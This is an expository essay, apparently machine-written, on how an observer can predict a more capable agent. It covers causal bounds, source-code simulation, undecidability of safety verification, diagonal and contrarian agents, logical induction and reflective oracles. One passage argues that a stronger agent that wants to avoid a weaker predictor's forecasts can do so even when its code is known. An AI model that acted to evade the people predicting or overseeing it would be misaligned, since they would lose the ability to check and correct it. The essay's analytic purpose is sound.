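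In the medical example, 40% of patients have z and recover on d1, while 20% have z and don't recover on d0. The smallest possible advantage of d1 is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which is its advantage in model 2. With the treatments swapped, no patients have z and don't recover on d1, while 20% have z and recover on d0, so the smallest possible advantage of d0 is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since both numbers are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Without any data both numbers would be −1, so she has learned something, but not enough to predict the choice.

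### When can the observer rule a decision out?

She can do so when the new situation is close to what usually happened before. Suppose 95% of patients already had blood pressure z. Among them, d1 worked for 90% and d0 for 20%. Then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 of all patients had z and recovered on d1, and 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 had z and failed on d0. The bound is

0.855 + 0.76 − 1 = 0.615.

In every model that fits the data, d1 succeeds at least 61.5 percentage points more often than d0, so the observer can rule out d0. If there are only two treatments, she can predict the agent's exact action. If there were a third, she would still have to compare it with d1.

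If the share of patients who already had z is p under either treatment, and d1 succeeds more often among these patients by a margin g, the condition becomes p(1 + g) > 1. With the margin of 0.7 in this example, p must be above about 59%. Since g can't exceed 1, p must be above one half whatever the margin. In the original example only 40% of patients had z, so the observer couldn't have ruled out a treatment at any success rates.

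Evidence from more environments can tighten the observer's bounds. Suppose a new situation fixes both the patients' blood pressure and their diet. In an ordinary clinic, only half the patients have that combination, so with the success rates above, the bound is 0.5 × 1.7 − 1 = −0.15. In another clinic, everyone follows the diet and 80% have the specified blood pressure. If the success rates are the same there, the bound is 0.8 × 1.7 − 1 = 0.36, and the observer can rule out d0. Theorem 2 covers agents grounded in several environments. The observer can use the best evidence about each decision from any of them, so adding environments never loosens her bounds.

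### Unspecified changes and hidden beliefs

So far, the observer and the agent both know exactly what has changed. Theorem 3 deals with an agent that knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how. The observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever she has seen the agent do. The lowest possible advantage of any decision over any other is −1, just as if she had no data, because the agent might interpret the change in a way that makes either decision look better.

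Partial information about the change restores some of the bounds. Bellot and colleagues consider moving the medical agent to a hospital with older patients, where the share with blood pressure z is 90% instead of 40%. If the agent knows this figure but not the reason for it, the bounds for patients with z are about −0.55 for d1 and −1 for d0. These are looser than the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 for the drug that gives everyone z. They may also be looser than necessary, so an agent that fails this test could still be predictable.

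Behaviour can't reveal some of an agent's beliefs, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an agent believes that its decision is fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose a decision succeeds for 70% of one group. The agent's model might imply that the same people would have succeeded anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time in the other group, so the difference could be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the agent believes its decision is unfair. The range is also always one unit wide, which is too wide to conclude that the agent believes its decision is nearly fair.

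### Rough models and proxy goals

A real agent's model will be only roughly right. Bellot and colleagues find that if the model's probability for any event can differ from the true one by up to 0.1, the medical bounds drop from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. These figures come from sampling possible models, which can miss the extremes; calculating the worst cases directly gives −0.6 and −0.9. The prediction in the 95% example still holds under the same error, because subtracting 0.1 from each of the two observed shares leaves a bound of 0.755 + 0.66 − 1 = 0.415.

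An agent may also fail to choose the best option when two are nearly equal. To allow for this, the observer can require the bound to exceed a positive margin instead of zero. A bound of 0.615 is large enough to predict even a fairly careless agent.

A mistake about the agent's goal weakens the bounds more. Suppose the agent pursues its own proxy for measured recovery, which counts at least 90% of measured recoveries as successes. The medical bounds become 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Bellot and colleagues present this as a sign that an observer can derive useful bounds without knowing the goal exactly.

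However, their assumption limits only how the agent treats measured recoveries. The agent might still count every measured failure as a success, in which case a bound of this form is never above zero. Even in the 95% example, the bound is 0.9 × 0.855 − 1 = −0.23, so the observer can no longer rule out d0. She would also need to know how often the agent counts measured failures as successes. If it does so for at most 10% of them, d1 succeeds at least 77% of the time by the agent's own standard and d0 at most 32%, so she can rule out d0 again.

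Facts about the world can also tighten the bounds. If the observer knows of a third variable that explains the statistical link between blood pressure and recovery, and the agent's model is consistent with this, patients who already had z are better evidence about those who didn't. But this knowledge comes from medicine, not from watching the agent.

### What does greater capability change?

The bounds are possible because the agent is competent. An agent with false beliefs about its own environment could do almost anything in a new one, whereas a grounded agent can have only a model that fits the data. The more environments it has mastered, the fewer models remain. But competence doesn't identify the model. In the medical example, agents with model 1 and model 2 are both perfectly competent in the original environment. To estimate the odds that the agent has a particular model, an observer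 needs more than the bounds, such as the prior probabilities used in Bayesian learning.

This obstacle is separate from Vinge's principle. The bounds of Bellot and colleagues would apply even to an observer with unlimited computing power, because several models fit the same data. In chess, the weaker player knows all the rules but can't work out all their consequences, a problem called logical uncertainty. Someone predicting a more capable agent in an unfamiliar situation may face both problems at once.

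A very capable agent can also leave less useful evidence about the effects of each treatment than a beginner who tries everything. The bounds require data on what happens after every possible decision, and an agent that has found the best treatment has no reason to keep using the other one. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the agent spent some time exploring, or at least that its recorded choices include every possible decision.

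Even so, the observer may be able to predict the outcome. Suppose models 1 and 2 are the only possibilities, and the agent knows which one is true. The observer can't tell whether it will choose d1 or d0, but in either case 80% of patients will recover. If other models are also possible, she can still predict that at least 40% will recover, because d1 achieves that in every model that fits the data and the agent will choose something at least as good.

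This forecast requires the agent to be right about the new situation, which grounding does not guarantee. If the agent has model 2 but the world follows model 1, the agent will switch to d0, and only 20% of patients will recover. Its record in the original clinic would be identical to that of an agent that chose correctly in the new situation.

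## What does having the source code settle, and what stays hard?

The two medical agents from the clinic have identical records, but one will switch treatments when the second drug arrives and the other won't. Someone who has watched them work can't tell which is which. If she has their code and the models they learned, she can run a copy of each program on a description of the new situation and see which treatment it chooses.

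A commenter on Arbital objects to Vinge's principle on the grounds that a person could use the same method to get Deep Blue's exact moves, by working through its computations on paper. The commenter admits that this would take far too long, but suspects that Deep Blue is therefore only faster than people and not better at chess.

### Running the program

The objection is right about the moves. Anyone who carries out a deterministic program's instructions correctly gets the program's output. To do this for a particular move, a predictor needs:

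- the complete code, including any numbers that the program learned in training;
- the program's internal state, such as results it has stored from earlier searches;
- the inputs it will receive, which in chess include the position and usually the time left on the clock;
- enough time to finish.

Working through the code by hand on paper would take too long. Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes, or 18 billion positions in all. A person who worked through one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 34,000 years to find the program's move.

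A computer helps, but the answer may still come too late. If the agent's decision takes 10¹⁵ steps and the predictor's computer performs 10⁹ steps a second, her calculation takes

10¹⁵ / 10⁹ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

An agent with hardware a thousand times faster than the predictor's makes the decision in 17 minutes, so her forecast arrives more than eleven days after the action. If she had the faster machine and the agent the slower one, she would know its decision more than eleven days in advance. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, imagines a computer that predicts a person's decisions before the person makes them, and thinks the person would find this demoralising.

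Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a cook who chooses each morning from thousands of possible breakfasts. Experimenters scan him and his apartment in the evening, lock the scan data and a computer in a safe, and only then start a perfect simulation. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can tell him what he is about to cook. If it finishes afterwards, they can only open the safe and show him that it gave the right answer. Krumm and Müller think this delay makes no difference to the question of free will, which is their interest. But it matters a great deal to a chess player who has to reply to the predicted move. A late answer is still useful to someone checking whether an agent ran the code it was supposed to run, or to someone who can stop the agent from acting until her calculation has finished.

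None of this refutes Vinge's principle. A player who can run Deep Blue's program within her own thinking time can play as well as Deep Blue, so Deep Blue is no longer the more capable agent. As for the commenter's suspicion, being faster is one way of being better at chess, because a player has to choose a move before the clock runs out.

### Are there shortcuts?

A predictor doesn't always have to repeat every step of the process it predicts. Krumm and Müller point out that astronomers can predict a gas planet's orbit from Kepler's laws without following its molecules. Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" for systems that allow no such shortcut, and he suspected that human decision-making was one of them. He gave examples but no exact definition. Under a later definition, a function is irreducible if any efficient program for finding, say, its hundredth value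 essentially has to find the first ninety-nine as well. Krumm and Müller note that it isn't clear how many functions meet this definition.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, is more definite. It implies that some problems take a minimum amount of time to solve, however well the program is written. For example, some problems can be solved in a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the input's length, but no program can solve them in a number proportional to the length itself. For an input of a million symbols, that could mean a trillion steps rather than a million.

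Lloyd applies the theorem to programs that answer yes or no within a time limit T, counting a failure to answer as a no. He concludes that any method that can work out the answer of every such program must take longer than T for some of them. Deep Blue might not be one of those. A predictor who cares only about Deep Blue can look for a shortcut that works just for that program.

The theorem also allows modest savings. On a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, packing several symbols into one can cut the number of steps by almost any constant factor. Each step then does more work, so this saves real time only if the hardware can handle the larger symbols just as quickly.

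Lloyd goes further and claims that anyone predicting a person's decisions must, on average, do at least as much computation as that person. His proof doesn't show this, because it concerns the hardest cases and not the average one. One of his own stories also counts against the claim. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant, where he would study the menu at length and feel that anything was possible. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would, without simulating his brain or having his source code.

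Krumm and Müller suggest another limit, unrelated to speed. They conjecture that a computer able to run any program can reproduce most programs' outputs only by working through some version of the original computation step by step. They haven't proved this, and much of their paper is about how to state it precisely. If it is true, making an exact forecast from the code usually means running a copy of the agent, so the forecast comes from the agent's reasoning rather than the predictor's.

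### Programs that may never finish

A predictor who has run a program for eleven days without getting an answer may not know whether the program needs another hour or will run forever. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no single method can do this correctly for every program and input.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) explains that a machine can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no machine can confirm every case in which a program never halts.

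Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. One example is playing only legal chess moves. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program contains the word "knight", because that is a property of the program's text, which anyone can check by reading.

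Whether a chess program always plays legally is undecidable in general. For any program M, we can write a chess program that plays an endless series of games and runs M for one more step before each move. It plays legally while M is running and makes an illegal move once M has stopped. This chess program always plays legally if and only if M never halts, so a method that could check the legality of every chess program would solve the halting problem.

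A list of approved programs wouldn't solve this problem. Any program can be rewritten in infinitely many ways without changing its behaviour, for instance by adding instructions that never run, so no finite list can include every program that plays legally.

However, neither theorem rules out proofs about a particular program. If a chess program passes every move through a final check that discards illegal ones, a proof that it plays legally may be short. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs meet a given standard, but developers can build an unlimited number of models that provably do, using a finite set of operations already proved safe. Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build this guarantee into a system's architecture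 instead of trying to impose it afterwards on an arbitrary model. They also want every system to include a constraint that forces it to stop after finitely many steps.

This works only if combining safe parts produces a safe whole. That is true of stopping, since a program that runs ten parts once each, in order, will stop if every part does. It is much less obvious for a standard such as not harming anyone, because two actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm together.

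A checking program can also accept a program only if it finds a proof that the program follows the rules. If its proof system is sound, the checker will never approve a program that breaks the rules, but it will reject some that follow them. A customer whose chess program fails the check can ask the programmer to rewrite it more simply. An opponent who only receives the finished program can't, and she learns very little if the checker finds no proof.

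The halting problem matters less for predicting a single move under a time limit, since the program will either move or run out of time. Lloyd points out that the answers of time-limited programs are always computable, but a computation can be possible in principle and still take too long to carry out. A program with just 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible input combinations. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A proof, if someone finds one, can cover every combination without testing each one.

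Lloyd also considers predictors that are allowed some mistakes. Any given method must still fail in some cases, although better methods can fail less and less often. A predictor who can't finish a computation may also assign probabilities to its possible results.

### The code doesn't include the situation

Even with a fast computer and an agent whose program always stops, a predictor can use the code only to work out what the agent would do in a given situation. She still needs to know which situation it will face.

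Suppose she wants to know a chess program's fourth move in advance, and the opponent has 30 legal replies to each of the first three. She has to run the program once for its first move, 30 times for its second, 900 for its third and 27,000 for its fourth, or 27,931 times in all. If each run takes three minutes, one computer needs about 58 days. She then has a complete table of the program's moves, nearly all of them for positions that will never arise. She could avoid most of this work by waiting for the opponent to move, but she would then have less warning.

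The problem is worse for an agent outside a board game, because almost anything might be an input. Krumm and Müller made the cook's case easier by keeping him at home overnight, so the experimenters could scan the whole apartment. If he had gone out, they would have had to simulate everyone he met. An agent's actions also affect what it sees next. If it asks someone a question, the predictor needs to know the answer, which isn't in the agent's code.

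Some programs use a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay. Their code shows what they will do with each number they might receive, but not which number they will receive. Full access therefore gives the exact probability of each possible action, and running the program again may produce a different action.

### An agent that does the opposite

So far the agent has taken no interest in the forecast. A different problem arises if it can work out what the predictor will conclude and then do something else. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, give the standard argument, called a diagonal argument, for agents that choose between 0 and 1:

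1. Suppose a program A can predict every agent. Given any agent's code and input, A always finishes and correctly outputs the agent's choice.
2. Write an agent R that receives some agent's code, uses A to find out what that agent would choose if given its own code, and chooses the opposite.
3. Give R its own code. R now uses A to find out what R itself will choose.
4. If A outputs 0, R chooses 1. If A outputs 1, R chooses 0.
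5. A is therefore wrong about R, unless it never finishes. Either way it can't predict every agent.

For any agent's code p, R(p) = 1 − A(p, p). Substituting R's own code for p gives R(R) = 1 − A(R, R), but a correct prediction requires A(R, R) = R(R). Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies both equations.

Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that free choice must involve something outside physics, which no computer could simulate. This doesn't follow from the argument, which shows that no program can do what A is supposed to do. R is an ordinary program with no special powers, and if A existed, writing R would take a few extra lines of code.

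It also depends on whether R can carry out A's calculation. Suppose A stops after T steps. R can run A for T steps and then reverse its answer, but this takes R somewhat longer than T. A second predictor with more time can run R, including its imitation of A, and predict R's choice correctly. Lloyd's proof about time-limited programs uses the same construction, and he notes that a computer can work out the contrary program's answer in a number of steps that grows like T². So each predictor fails on some agent, but a predictor with enough extra time can predict that agent.

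The argument also doesn't apply to agents that don't want to be contrary. If Lloyd's wife had announced his order in advance, he might well have eaten the chile rellenos anyway.

### Scriven and the unpredictable chooser

Half a century earlier, *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) used a similar idea to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. It began with predictions that defeat themselves. In one example, an insurance agent refuses to insure a driver because of his bad record. The agent never announces his prediction, but the driver infers from the refusal that the agent expects him to have another accident. He then drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong.

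In Scriven's main case, the chooser doesn't need even this hint. The case assumes that she chooses rationally among at least two options and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. It also assumes that she knows all the information the predictor is using and can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

Suppose the information implies that she will choose option A, but she works this out and chooses something else. The prediction was false, so some of the information must have been false too. If all of it is true, it can't imply any particular choice. An ordinary self-defeating prediction can still come true if the predictor doesn't reveal it, but that doesn't help here because there is no correct prediction to keep secret.

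One reply is that she is perfectly predictable, since she will always do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven answers that this narrows down her choice very little when she has many options. An onlooker who knows that the predictor expects the first of 100 options can rule out only that one. With two options, the onlooker would know her choice, but she may want to prove him wrong as well. According to Scriven, someone with n options can defeat up to n − 1 predictors at once. Scriven accepts that vaguer forecasts are safer. Anyone can predict that she will choose one of the 100 options, and can be fairly confident that she won't choose number 57.

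Scriven didn't think that such choices broke the laws of nature. Someone who learned afterwards what the chooser had calculated could explain her choice exactly. He also said the argument applied to computers, since it would be simple to program one to be contrary.

### Who runs out of time?

David Lewis, a philosopher, and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 with *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They accept that the chooser can defeat a prediction if she has time to duplicate it, but point out that Scriven's argument needs both sides to finish their calculations. If the predictor hasn't finished, his failure shows only that he needed more computing power. If the chooser hasn't finished, she doesn't know which option to avoid. Scriven assumed, without saying so, that both could have enough time at once. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise.

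A simple model shows how this premise can fail. Suppose each side has to simulate everything the other might calculate, plus ten steps of its own. If the predictor has P steps available and the chooser has C, then

- the predictor finishes only if P ≥ C + 10;
- the chooser finishes only if C ≥ P + 10.

They can't both be true, because together they would require P to be at least P + 20. If the predictor has a million steps and the chooser has 900,000, he predicts her choice and she can't find out what he predicted. If the numbers are reversed, she can avoid any prediction he makes. If each has a million, neither finishes and both have to guess.

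Lewis and Richardson think it is easy to accept by mistake the premise that a predictor and a chooser could both have enough computing power against each other. The premise doesn't follow from the fact that for any chooser, some predictor could have enough, and for any predictor, some chooser could. They regard Scriven's argument as a proof that the premise is false, since accepting it leads to his conclusion.

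The predictor can't succeed by working out his prediction and then reversing it. Lewis and Richardson point out that whatever steps his calculation takes, a chooser with enough time will duplicate the final result and do something else.

Lewis and Richardson also consider giving the chooser unlimited time, so that she can wait until she has either duplicated the prediction or established that the predictor can't finish. She would then defeat every predictor whose time is limited. But if her time can be unlimited, so can his, and neither would ever finish against the other. They deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle, and Scriven's chooser has a deadline anyway.

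Their reply refutes the claim that one person could be unpredictable to every possible predictor, but it is less reassuring for a predictor who is weaker than the agent she faces. The side with more computing power wins this contest, and a more capable agent often has more. If such an agent wants to avoid her predictions and knows how she makes them, it probably can, even if she has its complete code.

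### Ismail's impossibility theorem

Ismail used full access to argue for a limit on the agent instead of the predictor. Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, starts from the idea that a truly general AI should outperform people in games of every kind. These include zero-sum games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and general-sum games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides can gain. He proves that four assumptions can't all be true, although any three of them can:

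- the machine is superhuman in this sense;
- the human has access to the machine's strategy;
- the human is rational;
- the human is strategically unpredictable.

The game of matching pennies illustrates the conflict. The human and the machine each put down a coin, and the human wins if both show the same face. If she can read the machine's choice in its strategy, she matches it and wins. The machine could avoid this by predicting her choice, but the fourth assumption rules that out. It could also choose at random, but then each side wins half the time, so the machine doesn't outperform her.

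In chess she can do just as well by copying. Suppose she plays two games at once against the same program, one as White and one as Black, and repeats each of the program's moves on the other board. The two games are then identical, so she either wins one and loses one or draws both. The program can't outscore her, even if she is a beginner.

This trick works because the program does all the computing for her. If she has only the code, she has to run it on her own computer. When a move takes 10⁹ steps and her computer performs 10⁹ steps a second, she can copy the move after one second, and Ismail's assumption of access is realistic. When a move takes 10¹⁵ steps, she needs 11.6 days. She still has the machine's strategy in the sense that her files determine every move, but she can't use it during the game.

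The assumption of rationality raises the same difficulty, since logical uncertainty alone is enough to make it false. According to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), a machine may outperform a human who doesn't know how to choose the best action, or who can't get or understand the machine's strategy. In chess, no human knows how to choose the best action in every position, even after reading a strong program's code.

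Ismail's theorem is therefore compatible with a machine that beats every human at every game, as long as humans can't use its strategy in time. The argument resembles the one for Vinge's principle in reverse, since Ismail starts with a human who can use the machine's strategy and concludes that the machine can't outperform her in every game. We can't tell from either argument whether a particular person can run a given program fast enough on the computer she has.

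### What does each forecast cost?

A predictor who has the code needs about one run of the program for each situation that might arise to predict exactly what the agent will do, unless she finds a shortcut. She often can't start until the situation arises, and by then the agent has started too.

She can forecast the outcome before a match by having a copy of the program play 1,000 games against a model of its opponent. If each game takes two hours of computing, 100 computers will finish in 20 hours. If the copy wins 900 games, its chance of beating the model is about 90%, give or take two percentage points. The forecast is only as useful as the model, since she can't learn how the opponent will play from the program's code. A club player facing Deep Blue doesn't need the forecast, because she already knows that she will lose. It helps more when the two sides are close in strength, or when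 the program has no record.

The hardest part of establishing that a program has a property is finding a proof, which is easiest if the programmer wrote the program with one in mind. The predictor then only has to check the proof, which can take far less computing than the program uses to choose a move. She can do this on a slow computer, before the first game, without knowing any of the positions that will arise.

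## What probabilities can a limited agent assign to a stronger agent's choices?

A predictor who can't finish running an agent's code, and has no proof of what it will do, may still have to act before the agent does. For example, a chess player may have to choose a defence while her opponent's program is still searching, and it would help her to know how likely each of its replies is. Bayesian reasoning is the standard way to estimate these probabilities. The reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each (the prior). After each observation, she raises the probabilities of the hypotheses that made it likely and lowers those of the others.

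Suppose a chess player thinks her opponent is equally likely to be a cautious program, which exchanges queens 80% of the time, or a bold one, which does so 20% of the time. If it exchanges queens, she can use Bayes' theorem to raise her probability that it is the cautious program from 50% to 80%. This calculation assumes that she knows what each hypothesis predicts and that one of her hypotheses is true. Both assumptions are usually false when a predictor is weaker than the agent she is modelling.

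### What Bayesian reasoning takes for granted

Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of her beliefs. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, explains that the standard models of knowledge make the same assumption about what agents know. But if one of the chess player's hypotheses is a program that takes 11 days to choose a move, she can write the hypothesis down without knowing what it predicts. When her opponent moves, she can't tell whether the move counts for or against that hypothesis.

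The well-known Dutch book argument for obeying the laws of probability rests on the same assumption. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner accepts as fair but that together are sure to lose her money. According to this argument, a rational person never accepts one. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a bookmaker can exploit her just by knowing a logical fact that she doesn't. She may think 50 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if a known program exchanges queens in a certain position. A bookmaker who has already run the program can't lose to her, so by this standard anyone who isn't logically omniscient is irrational.

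The other assumption, called realizability, is that the predictor gives the true hypothesis a positive probability. Without it, a Bayesian predictor may never learn even a very simple pattern. Suppose an opponent alternates between heads and tails, but the predictor assumes that each move is independent of the last and that the chance of heads is either always 90% or always 10%.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
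|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her probability of heads | 50% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Opponent's move | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails |

After each heads, she favours the first hypothesis, and the following tails cancels that evidence. She follows Bayes' theorem exactly, yet she assigns 82% probability to the wrong move in every second round, however long the game lasts.

She could fix this by adding alternation to her list, but a fix like that isn't possible if her opponent is too large for her to model. A predictor with a billion bytes of memory can't store a trillion-byte program, let alone a separate hypothesis for every program the opponent might be. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about beliefs about logic. Any beliefs a computer can produce leave something out, because a set of axioms has more consequences than the computer can store.

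Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, avoids the problem by making the predictor more powerful than anything it predicts. His predictor gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions, and does as well as any computable predictor apart from a limited amount of extra error. But no computer can run it, so it is a poor model of a predictor who is weaker than her opponent.

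### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016 as a way of assigning probabilities without either assumption. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market:

1. The market deals in statements in a formal language, such as "program M exchanges queens in position 40". A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
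3. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every statement. A price of 30 cents means that she gives the statement a probability of 30%.
4. Traders buy and sell shares at her prices. A trader is a program that takes the day's number and the prices so far and produces a list of orders. It has to be efficient, which means that the number of steps it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
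5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount. A trader's risk is limited if there is some sum it can never lose more than, however the undecided statements turn out.

Suppose a limited agent prices "M exchanges queens" at 70 cents and "M retreats its queen" at 60 cents on the same turn. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.30. M can't do both, so the trader pays out at most $1 and gains at least 30 cents. If the agent keeps making this mistake in new positions, the trader's profits will grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to keep the prices of incompatible moves from adding up to much more than $1, even if it can't tell which move M will choose.

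This is a weaker requirement than avoiding every Dutch book, because she has to be safe only from traders whose strategies are quick to compute. The bookmaker who has run M can still take her money, but if running M takes too long in general, no efficient trader can use his method.

Traders also have to change their orders gradually as prices change. This lets the market handle an agent that does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Suppose M reads her price for "M exchanges queens" and exchanges them only if the price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would profit at every price. Because its orders must change gradually, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and her price settles near 50 cents. She can therefore have a stable probability despite the diagonal argument, but not a useful one.

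Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can find suitable prices. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices from which this large trader can't profit indefinitely.

### Forecasting a program that is too slow to run

Suppose M chooses a move in each of an endless series of positions, and computing its choice in position n takes 2ⁿ steps. Position 60 takes about 10¹⁸ steps, while a trader allowed n³ steps on day n has only 216,000 on day 60. The reasoner must still assign probabilities to statements about position 60 on that day.

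If all M's moves are legal, a trader can buy "M's move in position n is legal" every day and make money whenever the price is noticeably below $1. The price for each day's new position must therefore approach $1, long before anyone has computed the move. The reasoner learns that M's moves are legal without waiting for a proof about each position.

M's choice between two legal moves may have no pattern that an efficient trader can find. Suppose M exchanges queens in 30% of positions, apparently at random. If the reasoner kept the price at 20 cents, a trader could buy a share in every position and gain an average of 10 cents on each. If she kept it at 40 cents, a trader could sell shares and make the same profit. The price therefore approaches 30 cents. A logical inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of pi being a 7 in the same way.

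As with forecasts about Deep Blue, the market can assign a much higher probability to the result of a game than to any particular move. If M beats a certain opponent in every game, the price of "M wins game n" approaches $1, while the prices for each of its moves may stay spread over several possibilities.

More generally, a logical inductor is well calibrated in the long run if it gets suitable feedback on earlier forecasts. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), such feedback ensures that the inductor's average error stays close to zero. Otherwise, the average comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again but may drift away in between. For a program as slow as M, the answer for position 60 might arrive only after the reasoner has made thousands more forecasts, and a trader who has spotted her error has to wait just as long to be paid.

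A calibrated forecaster may still be very unsure which move is coming, but a rough probability is often better than waiting for a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction when an agent meets an unfamiliar program in a game. The agent can assign a probability to "this program will cooperate" and adjust it while the search for a proof continues.

### How soon does it learn?

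The theory gives no useful answer. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm's good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast it converges, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The logical induction criterion allows very bad early forecasts, because it forbids only unlimited profits and a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. A reasoner could price "M wins" at 1 cent for a million days, even though M always wins, and still be a logical inductor if her later prices were good enough. Someone who wants a forecast for a match next week can't rely on the criterion.

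The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues also has no way to prioritize the questions most relevant to a decision over other statements in the language. For a chess player with ten minutes left, those questions are about the position in front of her, and perhaps the two or three replies that would change her plan.

### The grain of truth problem

So far, M's choice has not depended on the reasoner, except in the version where M reads the price. A stronger agent may instead try to predict her and choose based on what it expects her to do.

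In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever, see each other's moves, and make the best reply to what they expect the others to do. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players learn to predict each other and eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, provided their priors contain a "grain of truth". In its simplest form, this means that each player gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using.

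This is realizability applied to games, and it is hard for both players to achieve at once. Suppose Rose's prior covers a class of strategies for Bill. She has to weigh all of them to find her best reply, so her own strategy tends to be more complicated than any in the class. If Bill's prior covers the same class, he has then given no weight to the strategy she actually uses. Adding her strategy to the class creates a new best reply, which may also be outside the class.

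The best reply to a prior over all computable strategies is in general not computable. Kusum describes a similar obstacle for prediction alone. Every program can be given an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions the program can't answer for itself. If the oracle's answers are fixed, this enlarges the class of hypotheses, but no program with that oracle can compute the best predictor for the larger class.

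Some small classes of strategies do contain best replies to their own members. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give an example from Kalai and Lehrer that uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round, or until either player has defected, and defects from then on. If Rose is sure that Bill will first defect in round 10, her best reply is usually to cooperate through round 8 and defect from round 9 on. In the cap-swapping game, defecting in round 9 gives her 4 that round instead of 3. Her reply belongs to the same class, so Bill can have a grain of truth about her.

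But this class doesn't include a player who forgives a single defection, or one who cooperates on odd-numbered rounds. The class of all possible strategies includes everyone, but it is too large for a prior to give each member a positive probability. For more than twenty years, nobody found a rich class between these extremes, and some results suggested that there wasn't one. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that, in many repeated games, no class can meet four conditions at once:

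- the players learn to predict each other;
- the class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two moves;
- every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there, whose moves the randomised strategy always makes with at least some fixed probability;
- each player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies, the coin game that illustrated Ismail's theorem, shows the difficulty in a single round. This time Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code.

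Neither Anna nor Ben can predict the other by running the other's code, because Anna's program would run Ben's, which would run Anna's, and so on without end. No other method could give both of them a correct prediction either. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains that if Anna were going to play heads, Ben would foresee it and play tails, but then Anna would foresee that and play tails too. Giving both players a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help, because it can't in general predict a program that uses the same device. Wyeth and colleagues compare the situation to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley expects him to think.

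Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a reflective oracle. A program can query it to find out whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program could ask an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always said no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The only consistent oracle says yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

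In matching pennies, let a be the probability that Anna plays heads and b the probability that Ben does. Anna wins with probability b if she plays heads and 1 − b if she plays tails. To compare them, she uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

(b − (1 − b) + 1) / 2 = b,

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than ½. She plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Ben wins with probability 1 − a if he plays heads, so his question becomes whether 1 − a is greater than ½.

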